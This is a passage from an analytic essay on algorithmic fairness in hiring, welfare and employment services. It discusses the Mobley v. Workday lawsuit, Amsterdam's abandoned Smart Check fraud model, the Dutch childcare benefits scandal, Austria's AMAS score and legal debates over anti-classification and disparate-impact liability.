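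That comparison makes the model look worse than it was. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, employers called back about 6.5 percent of Black applicants and 9.7 percent of White ones. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about 90 percent of Black applicants and 92 percent of White ones, so White applicants were only about 2 percent more likely to advance. But a tool that advances nine applicants in ten does little screening. Under more realistic conditions, Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points, and the largest of these exceeds both callback rates in the experiment with human employers.

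Having a person make the final decision may not remove a model's bias. In a 2025 experiment, Wilson and colleagues found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions.

Algorithms can also lead employers to consider people whom their recruiters would overlook. The economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman argue in *Hiring as Exploration* that an ordinary model favors the kinds of applicants a company already knows, and so never learns much about the rest. Suppose a company has interviewed 500 applicants from familiar colleges and found 30 percent worth hiring, but has interviewed only 10 from an unfamiliar college and found 2 worth hiring. An ordinary model ranks applicants from the familiar colleges higher, because 30 percent is more than 20 percent. But with so few interviews, the true share at the unfamiliar college could plausibly be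 as high as 50 percent. An exploring algorithm scores applicants higher when there is more uncertainty about them, so the company interviews more people from the unfamiliar college and learns how many are worth hiring.

Using a large company's recruiting records, the economists estimated that exploration would make interviewees more diverse and more likely to be hired. An ordinary model also raised the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The economists measured quality mainly by the company's own hiring decisions, so the result shows that exploration selected people the company wanted, who weren't necessarily the best workers.

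### Mobley v. Workday

Few applicants have sued over hiring software. The best-known case began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruiting software many large employers use. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that companies using Workday's tools rejected all of his more than 100 job applications, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours.

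Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit* describes the proxies that Mobley believes revealed his protected traits. His degree from a historically Black college could indicate his race, his graduation year could indicate his age, and personality tests could indicate his disability. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing staff, which would teach it those employers' past biases. Workday denies this and says its technology considers only qualifications.

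Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the court had to decide whether applicants could sue it. In January 2024, the court dismissed the case because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court let that claim proceed. Employers had allegedly given Workday their traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants, according to the law firm Proskauer. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about unintended effects. Mobley may restore the claims about intent if evidence emerges, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

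A good ethical reason to hold vendors responsible is that they can look for patterns across employers that no single employer can see. Local Law 144 instead puts every duty on employers, although most lease their tools and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the training data.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age discrimination claim against Workday as a group, called a collective. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Lin answered that everyone's claim depended on the same question, whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the standard at this stage is low and courts look more closely after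 both sides have exchanged evidence, so the decision did not mean that the evidence was strong.

On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let a claim proceed that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it through the right procedure.

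The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored or screened most of these people, and that employers made the decisions. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data exchanged in the case contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

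If Workday is right about the data, the plaintiffs will have serious difficulty showing a disparate impact by age, because they need selection rates for applicants both over and under 40. They might estimate ages from graduation years, with some error. Missing data can't show that the software treats older applicants fairly, but the plaintiffs have the burden of proof.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so they would report rejections whatever the software did. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success rates at employers with and without the features. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

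### When one tool shuts people out everywhere

Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when the same rule rejects a person wherever they apply. Suppose ten employers each use a tool that rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants for no good reason. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, only about one qualified applicant in 10 million will be rejected by all ten employers. If the employers share one tool that makes the same mistakes every time, all ten will reject the same 20 percent. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an auditor who checks only one employer can't tell them apart.

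Workday's size makes this concern plausible. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software, and the plaintiffs cite testimony that its recruiting system handled over 356 million applications in 2024. They also allege that applicants often can't advance without passing its algorithmic screening. If so, someone the software misjudges could lose access to a large part of the job market.

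Workday, by contrast, says that two different companies built the three disputed features, using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. One feature compares a résumé with a job posting, so the same person could do badly at one employer and well at another. Fewer than a fifth of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had turned on any of the three.

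Mobley's many rejections don't settle the question. The 356 million applications led to about 27 million job offers, or one for every 13 applications, and many applicants have worse odds. Someone with a 3 percent chance at each job would be rejected 100 times in a row about 5 percent of the time, even if every decision were independent. To find out whether Creel and Hellman's argument applies, an investigator would need to follow the same applicants across employers, check whether the software repeatedly gave them low scores for irrelevant reasons, and measure how much those scores affected the decisions.

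Such an investigation might also find people whom the software excludes for reasons unrelated to any protected characteristic, such as an unusual résumé format. They have the same moral complaint under Creel and Hellman's argument, but discrimination law generally doesn't protect them, and a Local Law 144 audit would not count them as a group.

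## How are welfare and employment-office systems judged?

A job applicant rejected by one employer can try another, but an Amsterdam resident who needs welfare has to apply to the city. The city also has powers that lenders and employers lack. If its staff doubt an application, they can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and they may delay payments while they investigate. Evaluators of welfare software therefore worry most about false positives, the people it flags as suspicious even though their applications are in order.

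Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a system meant to make fewer of these errors. The city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran tests for them on real applications, so its attempt is unusually well documented.

### How Smart Check worked

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and pass doubtful ones to investigators. The city finds no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

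*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes the city's model, which used 15 features of each application to calculate a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The features included the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects a score.

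The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". More than half of these cases were labeled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. The model therefore learned mostly from people somebody had already found suspicious. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective judgment. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with foreigners, the model could learn the same bias.

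### One model, four measures

The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all the people in each group. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so no group should carry more of that burden than another. It also considered comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong, but thought this focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

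Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model. The last column shows which group the model appears to treat worse on each measure.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Apparent bias against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
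| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those whose applications did not need investigation (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |

Demographic parity compares the two groups' figures in the first row, predictive parity those in the second, and equalized odds those in the last, along with false negatives. The city's criterion is in the third row. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation. As with COMPAS, unequal base rates help explain why the measures disagree.

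The apparent bias against Dutch applicants is the least secure of these results, because errors in the investigators' labels could easily explain it. The model flagged 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 354 of those flags were correct according to the labels. If investigators had been wrong about one in ten of those 354 and had made no such mistakes about Dutch applicants, 40 percent of flags would be wrong in both groups.

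The city's own criterion can be met even when applicants who have done nothing wrong are more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. Suppose the developers had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the third row to 13.70 percent, to match the Dutch figure. In these data, only 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants had applications that did not need investigation, compared with 53 percent of Dutch applicants, so the same rate of wrongful flags would be spread over a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

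This matters less in everyday use, because the last two rows of the table are almost the same if nearly everyone is innocent. An advisory council told the city that only about 3 percent of welfare applications are fraudulent. The city's criterion is also easier to check, because it requires investigating only the people the model flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the people the model didn't flag had made mistakes.

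### Correcting the model

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and city experts re-examined the applications the model flagged. The test had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14 percent more often than women.

The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83. Among those who did not deserve investigation, they could count each Western applicant as 0.83 cases and each non-Western applicant as 1.25. Half of each group would then appear to deserve investigation,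 so features that distinguish the groups would be less useful for the algorithm's predictions.

In the city's tests, reweighting nearly eliminated the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed about 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained, and the gap in how often flags were wrong grew.

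The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. Lighthouse Reports discovered this. The city had not included parenthood in its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem. Balancing errors by nationality does not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in a particular postal code. Checking every combination is impractical because five yes-or-no characteristics already produce 32 groups, and 1,600 applications would average only 50 per group.

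### The 2023 pilot

In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. The biases were now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

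Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low. The model had learned from data in which most people deserved investigation, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the biases reversed. They may have reversed because weights chosen to balance errors among past suspects don't balance them among everyone who applies.

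Chance may also have contributed to the difference. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. That gap is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, so chance could easily explain it. If the rates were instead 30 and 36.6 percent, the relative difference would be the same, but the gap would be 2.8 standard deviations from zero. A figure such as "22 percent more often" therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

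The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive, which is compatible with the journalists' findings, since a gap can be real in the pilot and still be too uncertain to generalize from. But its statement that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, contradicts those findings. Lighthouse Reports also points out that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

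### Does narrowing one gap always widen another?

The impossibility theorems about fairness concern exact equality, so they do not prevent gaps between groups from shrinking on several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore went too far in concluding from Amsterdam's experience that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

The first model's results provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had canceled the flags of one in five flagged non-Dutch applicants, chosen at random. The table shows the expected gaps between the groups, in percentage points, and the gaps that a perfectly accurate model would produce.

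| Measure | First model | After canceling one in five non-Dutch flags | Perfectly accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 | 0 |

Randomly canceling flags narrows three of the four gaps and leaves the other unchanged, which disproves the claim. It would still be a poor policy, because the city would miss about 71 more faulty applications for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and would have to treat people differently by nationality. A perfectly accurate model would narrow all four gaps, which suggests that better information could narrow several of them without random cancellations.

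Reweighting narrowed one gap and widened another in Amsterdam. This result comes from one correction to one model, and a city that mistook it for a mathematical law might stop looking for better data.

### Returning to the caseworkers

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the Smart Check project because the city could not be certain of meeting its own condition that the system not discriminate unintentionally. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

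The discrimination continued after the project ended, because the city went back to using caseworkers, who were also biased. Before the pilot, the city had tested them in the same way as the model and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Few organizations make this comparison before they introduce software. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that returning to caseworkers was itself a decision with biased results. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

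If the journalists are right about the pilot, the model led to more investigations without finding problems much more reliably. It therefore caused extra harm for little benefit, which was a good reason to stop whether or not the model was more biased than the caseworkers. If the city's account is right, stopping is harder to defend, since the model may have been better than the caseworkers and no more biased. In either case, the city now knows about a disparity in its own staff's decisions, and under most accounts of wrongful discrimination it would have to look for a remedy.

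The public record of the project is also misleading. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, correctly marks Smart Check as out of use. But it doesn't explain why the city gave up, and it still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff do.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

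Amsterdam's officials were cautious partly because of a national scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, with nationality as one of the risk factors. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

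The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality as a risk indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had not needed nationality for that purpose. In 2021, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

A model that gives a parent a higher risk score for not being Dutch discriminates directly, so this case can be classified without a fairness metric. Smart Check did not use nationality, so its critics had to show a disparity in its results and then argue about which measure mattered.

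The two cases also differ in what happened after the system flagged someone. In the childcare scandal, officials treated innocent people as fraudsters for years. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which families suffered, but perhaps not how many. Comparing groups can't detect this harm, because a system that ruined Dutch and foreign families at equal rates would pass that test.

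The scandal was part of a wider pattern. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, list eight Dutch government systems they consider discriminatory. One was a tax-fraud database that recorded some people's "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques. Another was Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, which used 315 variables, including several about motherhood and language courses. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

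### Austria's employment score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a scoring system called AMAS to decide how to help unemployed people. It estimated each person's chance of finding a job and sorted people into high, medium and low groups. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the system used nine kinds of data, including age, sex, health and care responsibilities. People in the medium group could receive every kind of support. Those in the low group could use most services but not expensive specialized training.

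The Austrian employment agency's formula deducted points for being a woman. It also deducted points from women with children but not from men with children, as Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* reports. In *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2019) considered the system very likely illegal. Its defenders replied that the score only described the labor market, where women have more trouble finding work.

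This may be a good defense of the prediction, but it does not justify how the AMS planned to use it. Suppose the low group includes everyone with less than a 25 percent chance of finding work, and a man and a woman with otherwise identical records score 26 and 24 percent. Only the man can take an expensive course. If employers' prejudice explains the difference in scores, the state would be compounding an injustice in Hellman's sense. Some people might also find it demeaning for a public office to count being a woman as a deficit.

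The same deduction can help a woman near the upper boundary by moving her from the high group to the medium group, where she is eligible for more intensive support. If the model wrongly places a woman in the high group, she may get too little help. To tell whether the deduction leaves women worse off overall, an evaluator would need to know how many women are near each boundary and how much the support is worth to them. Using sex in the formula is direct discrimination against the women who lose support because of it, even if other women benefit.

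The AMS wanted to make its support more efficient by concentrating it on the medium group. But a person's chance of finding work doesn't show how much a course would improve it. A course that raises one person's chance from 20 to 40 percent does more good than one that raises another's from 50 to 55 percent, yet AMAS would have reserved the most expensive courses for people with better chances.

Austria's courts have not settled whether the deduction was discriminatory, because the AMAS case was about data protection. In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned the system, partly because it considered the scores a prohibited form of automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December. Three years later, the highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment and ordered a new review.

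On September 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). It found that the advisers, not the software, made the decisions, and that they had to interview each job seeker and could overrule the score. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Eurofound, an EU research agency, describes the ruling as supporting continued use of AMAS, but the AMS can no longer use it. The AMS had to delete the data in 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, has ruled out a revival, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

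The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendations. The court answered that the AMS had trained its advisers to judge independently, monitored how often they changed scores, and prevented the software from overwriting their corrections. These precautions are sensible, but the nationwide system never started, so nobody knows how often advisers would have disagreed with it.

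Human review protects people less when the screening itself burdens them. In Amsterdam, one employee was supposed to check each application the system flagged, a second to investigate and a third to make the final decision. An innocent applicant who was flagged might still receive benefits, but only after the investigation that the city had wanted to spare them.

### Setting standards in advance

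Public bodies increasingly try to identify such problems before they use a system. The best-known Dutch method is the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which Utrecht University's Data School created. It guides officials through the laws and values that a proposed algorithm could affect, so they have to state what they want to achieve and whose rights are at risk.

Amsterdam completed this assessment, a data protection assessment and several other reviews for Smart Check. An independent privacy commission, Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, and the pilot went ahead. De Zwart thought the city had used every tool that experts on responsible AI recommend and had still continued with a bad idea.

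Van Schie and colleagues argue that the Dutch assessment pays too little attention to the history of a policy. Dutch welfare officials had suspected single mothers and migrants long before they had software, and officials who are used to these assumptions may not notice them in a list of variables. The researchers propose examining each variable against that history before anyone builds a model. This could have caught much of what was wrong in Rotterdam, where the variables pointed to migrant mothers. It would have been less effective in Amsterdam, where biases appeared even though the developers had already removed the obvious variables.

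Outsiders have trouble judging whether such assessments work. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) requested algorithm impact assessments from the ten largest Dutch municipalities, and eight missed the legal deadline. The group concluded that public information about municipal algorithms is inadequate. If officials drop a project early because of an assessment, it may never appear in a register, so the visible cases are mostly ones in which the assessment did not stop the project.

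The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires a similar assessment from public bodies that use high-risk systems, including those that help decide who is eligible for benefits. The assessment must describe whom the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what the public body will do if something goes wrong. The requirement was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, possibly until December 2027.

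### Advice on individual variables

The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit asks a panel to judge a particular case instead of giving officials a list of questions. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), a panel of experts and interested parties considered which variables a city may use to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The panel based its advice on the model Rotterdam used until 2021.

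The panel accepted algorithmic profiling only under strict conditions. It approved variables such as missed appointments, reminders to supply documents and type of household. It rejected sex, postal code, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist, and staff members' impressions of a person's assertiveness or professional appearance. The panel considered Rotterdam's type of model too complex to explain to the people it selected.

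The panel's standard depends on what happens to the people selected. The panel would allow more variables if the city contacts people to help correct mistakes than if it treats them as suspects. For example, a low-literacy variable might help the city find people who need help with a form. This fits the harm-based account of discrimination, because the same disparity can benefit a group in one program and burden it in another.

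The panel also recommended checking some people at random. Random checks burden people nobody suspects, but they show how common errors are in each group, which past investigations can't do reliably. Amsterdam could have used such a sample to test whether the large difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in its training data was real.

The panel's advice is not binding, and it came after Rotterdam had stopped using the model. Other advisers might have reached different conclusions. The panel considered age an acceptable variable, while Amsterdam's advisory council called using it discriminatory. Publishing reasons for each variable at least lets people see where they disagree.

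### Who should choose the criterion?

Amsterdam's officials chose the fairness criterion for Smart Check, although other people would bear the consequences. The city did consult its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other residents. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel* cites the council as an example of a citizen panel, a form of consultation originally modeled on the jury.

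The city first presented its plan to the council in late 2021. In response to the council's criticism, the developers used fewer variables in the model and removed age. In March 2022 the council advised the city to abandon the project, but the city went ahead and tested the model.

The council's main objection was that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent. A different fairness criterion could not have resolved this. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 100 applications, including 20 of the fraudulent ones. The city would then investigate 80 innocent people. Equalizing the errors between groups would change who those 80 people are, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks 80 is too many.

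*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a fair system should pass both a formal test and an assessment by the people subject to it. The research is at an early stage and has no results yet. The paper acknowledges that people often judge a system from an incomplete or mistaken idea of how it works, which is a reason to explain the system before asking for their judgment. It would be a poor reason to ignore the council's judgment in Amsterdam, because the council heard a detailed presentation. Two of the council's concerns, discrimination and limited usefulness, later became reasons for ending the Amsterdam project.

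Letting affected people choose would not remove the conflicts between them. In the city's tests, reweighting helped applicants with non-Western nationalities and hurt full-time parents, so a committee of migrants and a committee of parents might have chosen differently. Elected politicians are better placed to settle such conflicts, but Amsterdam's city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, complained that the city had informed the council instead of asking it to vote. She thought officials' careful protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified at all.

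Smart Check provides the strongest evidence that standards set in advance can change a decision. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally. When the city could not show from the pilot that the model met this condition, Groot Wassink stopped the project, even though some of his staff wanted another year of testing. The assessments and consultations had raised the right concerns, but the project ended only once there were measured results and an official willing to act on them.

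De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city has since introduced a tool slightly closer to this, though it only helps people who apply. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, software has picked out qualifying requests for municipal tax relief since July 2025, and a staff member makes the final decision. If the software misses someone, that person may wait longer for relief but does not face a fraud investigation.

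## May groups be treated differently in order to reduce a disparity?

Many corrections for indirect discrimination use protected characteristics. Amsterdam's developers reweighted past welfare cases by nationality, and the researchers who studied the Kansas outreach program set separate cut-offs by race. Someone who loses a place because of such a correction may reasonably ask whether the organization has replaced indirect discrimination with direct discrimination.

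### Which corrections treat individuals differently?

One way to check whether a system treats people differently by group is to change only the group on a person's record, as in a paired test, and see whether the decision changes.

| Use of group data | Does changing an applicant's recorded group change the decision? | Does group data help determine the rule for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring results by group | No | No, unless somebody acts on the results |
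| Choosing among models by their results for each group | No | Yes |
| Training with group data, then leaving it out of the finished model | No | Yes |
| Applying separate cut-offs | Yes, if the score falls between the cut-offs | Yes |

Separate cut-offs are the clearest case of treating groups differently. If a lender approves women who score at least 70 and men who score at least 75, it rejects a man who scores 72 but would approve a woman with the same score. Measuring each group's results treats nobody differently, although it may require sensitive records.

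Using group data to choose or train a model is harder to classify. Suppose a lender switches to an equally accurate model that approves more women, and the new model refuses a man whom the old one would have approved. It would also refuse a woman with the same finances, so it does not treat him differently for being a man. But he could object that the lender chose the model because of its effects on men and women. The officials who designed literacy tests for voters also chose a neutral-looking rule for its effect on a group, and Altman calls that direct discrimination.

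Those officials wanted to exclude people, whereas the lender wants to stop refusing women who would repay. The two models are equally accurate, so the man has no better claim to the old one than a woman has to the new one. His objection would be stronger if the new model were less accurate, or if the lender kept switching models until women received a fixed share of its loans.

Legal scholars disagree about race-aware systems. Chien and colleagues cite Barocas and Selbst among those who argue that these systems are unlawful disparate treatment, and Hellman among those who accept them with safeguards.

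### Corrections that work through proxies

Developers often use race or sex to train a model but leave it out of the finished model's inputs, hoping to reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently. Lipton and colleagues (2018) called these methods "disparate learning processes" and showed that if other inputs correlate with group membership, the finished model still treats the groups differently through those inputs. It also favors some members of a group over others for irrelevant reasons, and it generally gives up more accuracy than necessary for the same reduction in disparity.

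*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of computer science applicants. A model that has to select men and women equally often, but cannot use sex as an input, may favor applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those from male-dominated ones such as machine learning.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and a department admits 32 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women in each subfield. It wants equal overall rates without adding places. The table compares adjusting admission rates only by subfield with setting separate cut-offs for men and women.

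| Applicants | Number | Original rate | Correction by subfield | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in machine learning | 900 | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Men in human-computer interaction | 100 | 32% | 62% | 26% |
| Women in machine learning | 600 | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| Women in human-computer interaction | 400 | 20% | 50% | 26% |
| All men | 1,000 | 32% | 26% | 26% |
| All women | 1,000 | 20% | 26% | 26% |

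Both corrections achieve demographic parity, but the correction by subfield halves the chances of women in machine learning, who were already at a disadvantage, and nearly doubles those of men in human-computer interaction. It also gives women a reason to avoid machine learning, which could make the field even more male. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* warns that such corrections may amplify the injustice they are meant to address.

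Lipton and colleagues concluded that it is better to treat groups differently in the open than through proxies. This is a good argument against rewarding an input merely because it correlates with sex, but not against dropping an irrelevant requirement or collecting better data, since neither depends on a proxy. Developers can look for such use of proxies by checking who gains and loses within each group, as well as comparing the group totals.

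### Two principles of equality

The dispute over group-aware corrections reflects two views of what equality requires. Under the anti-classification principle, decision-makers should not sort people by protected characteristics. Under the anti-subordination principle, they should not entrench a group's disadvantage, and may have to consider group membership to reduce it. Chien and colleagues take the distinction from a 2003 article by the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel, and report that machine-learning researchers have mostly followed anti-classification.

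The best argument for anti-classification is that the person who loses out may have done nothing to cause the other group's disadvantage, may be poor himself, and can't change his race. A practical argument is that anyone allowed to sort people for good purposes has to decide which groups deserve help, how much and for how long, and governments have a bad record of making such decisions about race. Racial categories are also crude. A lower standard for Black applicants would help the wealthy immigrant in Eidelson's example but not a poor white applicant.

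Defenders of anti-subordination answer that ignoring a person's group doesn't make a decision independent of it. The mortgage lender described earlier never uses ethnicity, but it refuses many reliable minority applicants because of where they live, which is a result of segregation. The history of using race to keep whole groups down also helps explain why sorting people by race is usually worse than sorting them by their earlobes. On this view, a rule that helps a disadvantaged group is not equivalent to one that excludes it. However, someone still has to decide which groups are subordinated and when they no longer are.

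### A lower standard for one group

Suppose the mortgage lender accepts minority applicants with up to a 15 percent chance of default, but keeps its limit of 10 percent for everyone else. Of every 1,000 minority applicants, it now approves 100 more, of whom 88 repay and 12 default. The nurse, whose score is 12 percent, gets her mortgage, but a mechanic from the majority with the same score does not.

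Anti-classification forbids treating people differently because of their group, so by that principle the lender wrongs the mechanic. The lender can't reply that he is a greater risk than someone in the other group with the same score, because its scores are calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. It could instead stop using zip codes or raise the limit for everyone, since either change would apply the same rule to both groups.

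Under anti-subordination, the lower standard is defensible because 88 more families keep homes in a community that landlords and banks once held back. Refusing the mechanic a loan barely affects the majority's standing. But this doesn't explain why he, rather than the lender or the public, should bear the burden of what those landlords and banks did. Raising the limit for everyone would shift more of that burden to the lender.

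Anti-subordination does not justify every lower standard either. When the two-group lender gave group B the same error rates as group A, the approval gap shrank, but B ended up worse off because so many of its extra borrowers defaulted.

Anti-classification is hardest to defend when the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups. Suppose a lender's poor records on minority applicants lead it to overestimate their risk, so that those scored at 12 percent default only 8 percent of the time. A single cut-off then holds them to a stricter standard. If the lender may not use ethnicity to correct the scores, it has to keep making a known error until it finds better data. A separate cut-off for minority applicants would come closer to treating equally risky people alike.

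In US employment law, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-off scores, by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The same act wrote liability for unintended effects into Title VII. Congress evidently wanted employers to remove unjustified barriers without scoring people differently by group. The current dispute is about whether that liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race.

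### The case against liability for effects

In Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), signed on April 23, President Trump argued that liability for unintended effects all but requires businesses to consider race and balance their results. He told federal agencies to give cases based on this liability low priority, review pending ones and reconsider existing court settlements. He also described the liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, which is an exaggeration because a justified practice can be lawful despite its effects.

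The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, developed the argument in its June 9, 2026 opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office reasons that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results, and that employers who fear being sued over unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. Because the government may not discriminate by race without an exceptionally strong justification, it may not pressure employers into doing so either. The office concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and that courts should use disparities only to uncover probable intentional discrimination.

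To make Title VII fit this view, the Office of Legal Counsel proposes three limits:

- An employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
- A plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- A plaintiff must identify an alternative with a smaller disparity that is equally effective, taking its cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, that is not enough.

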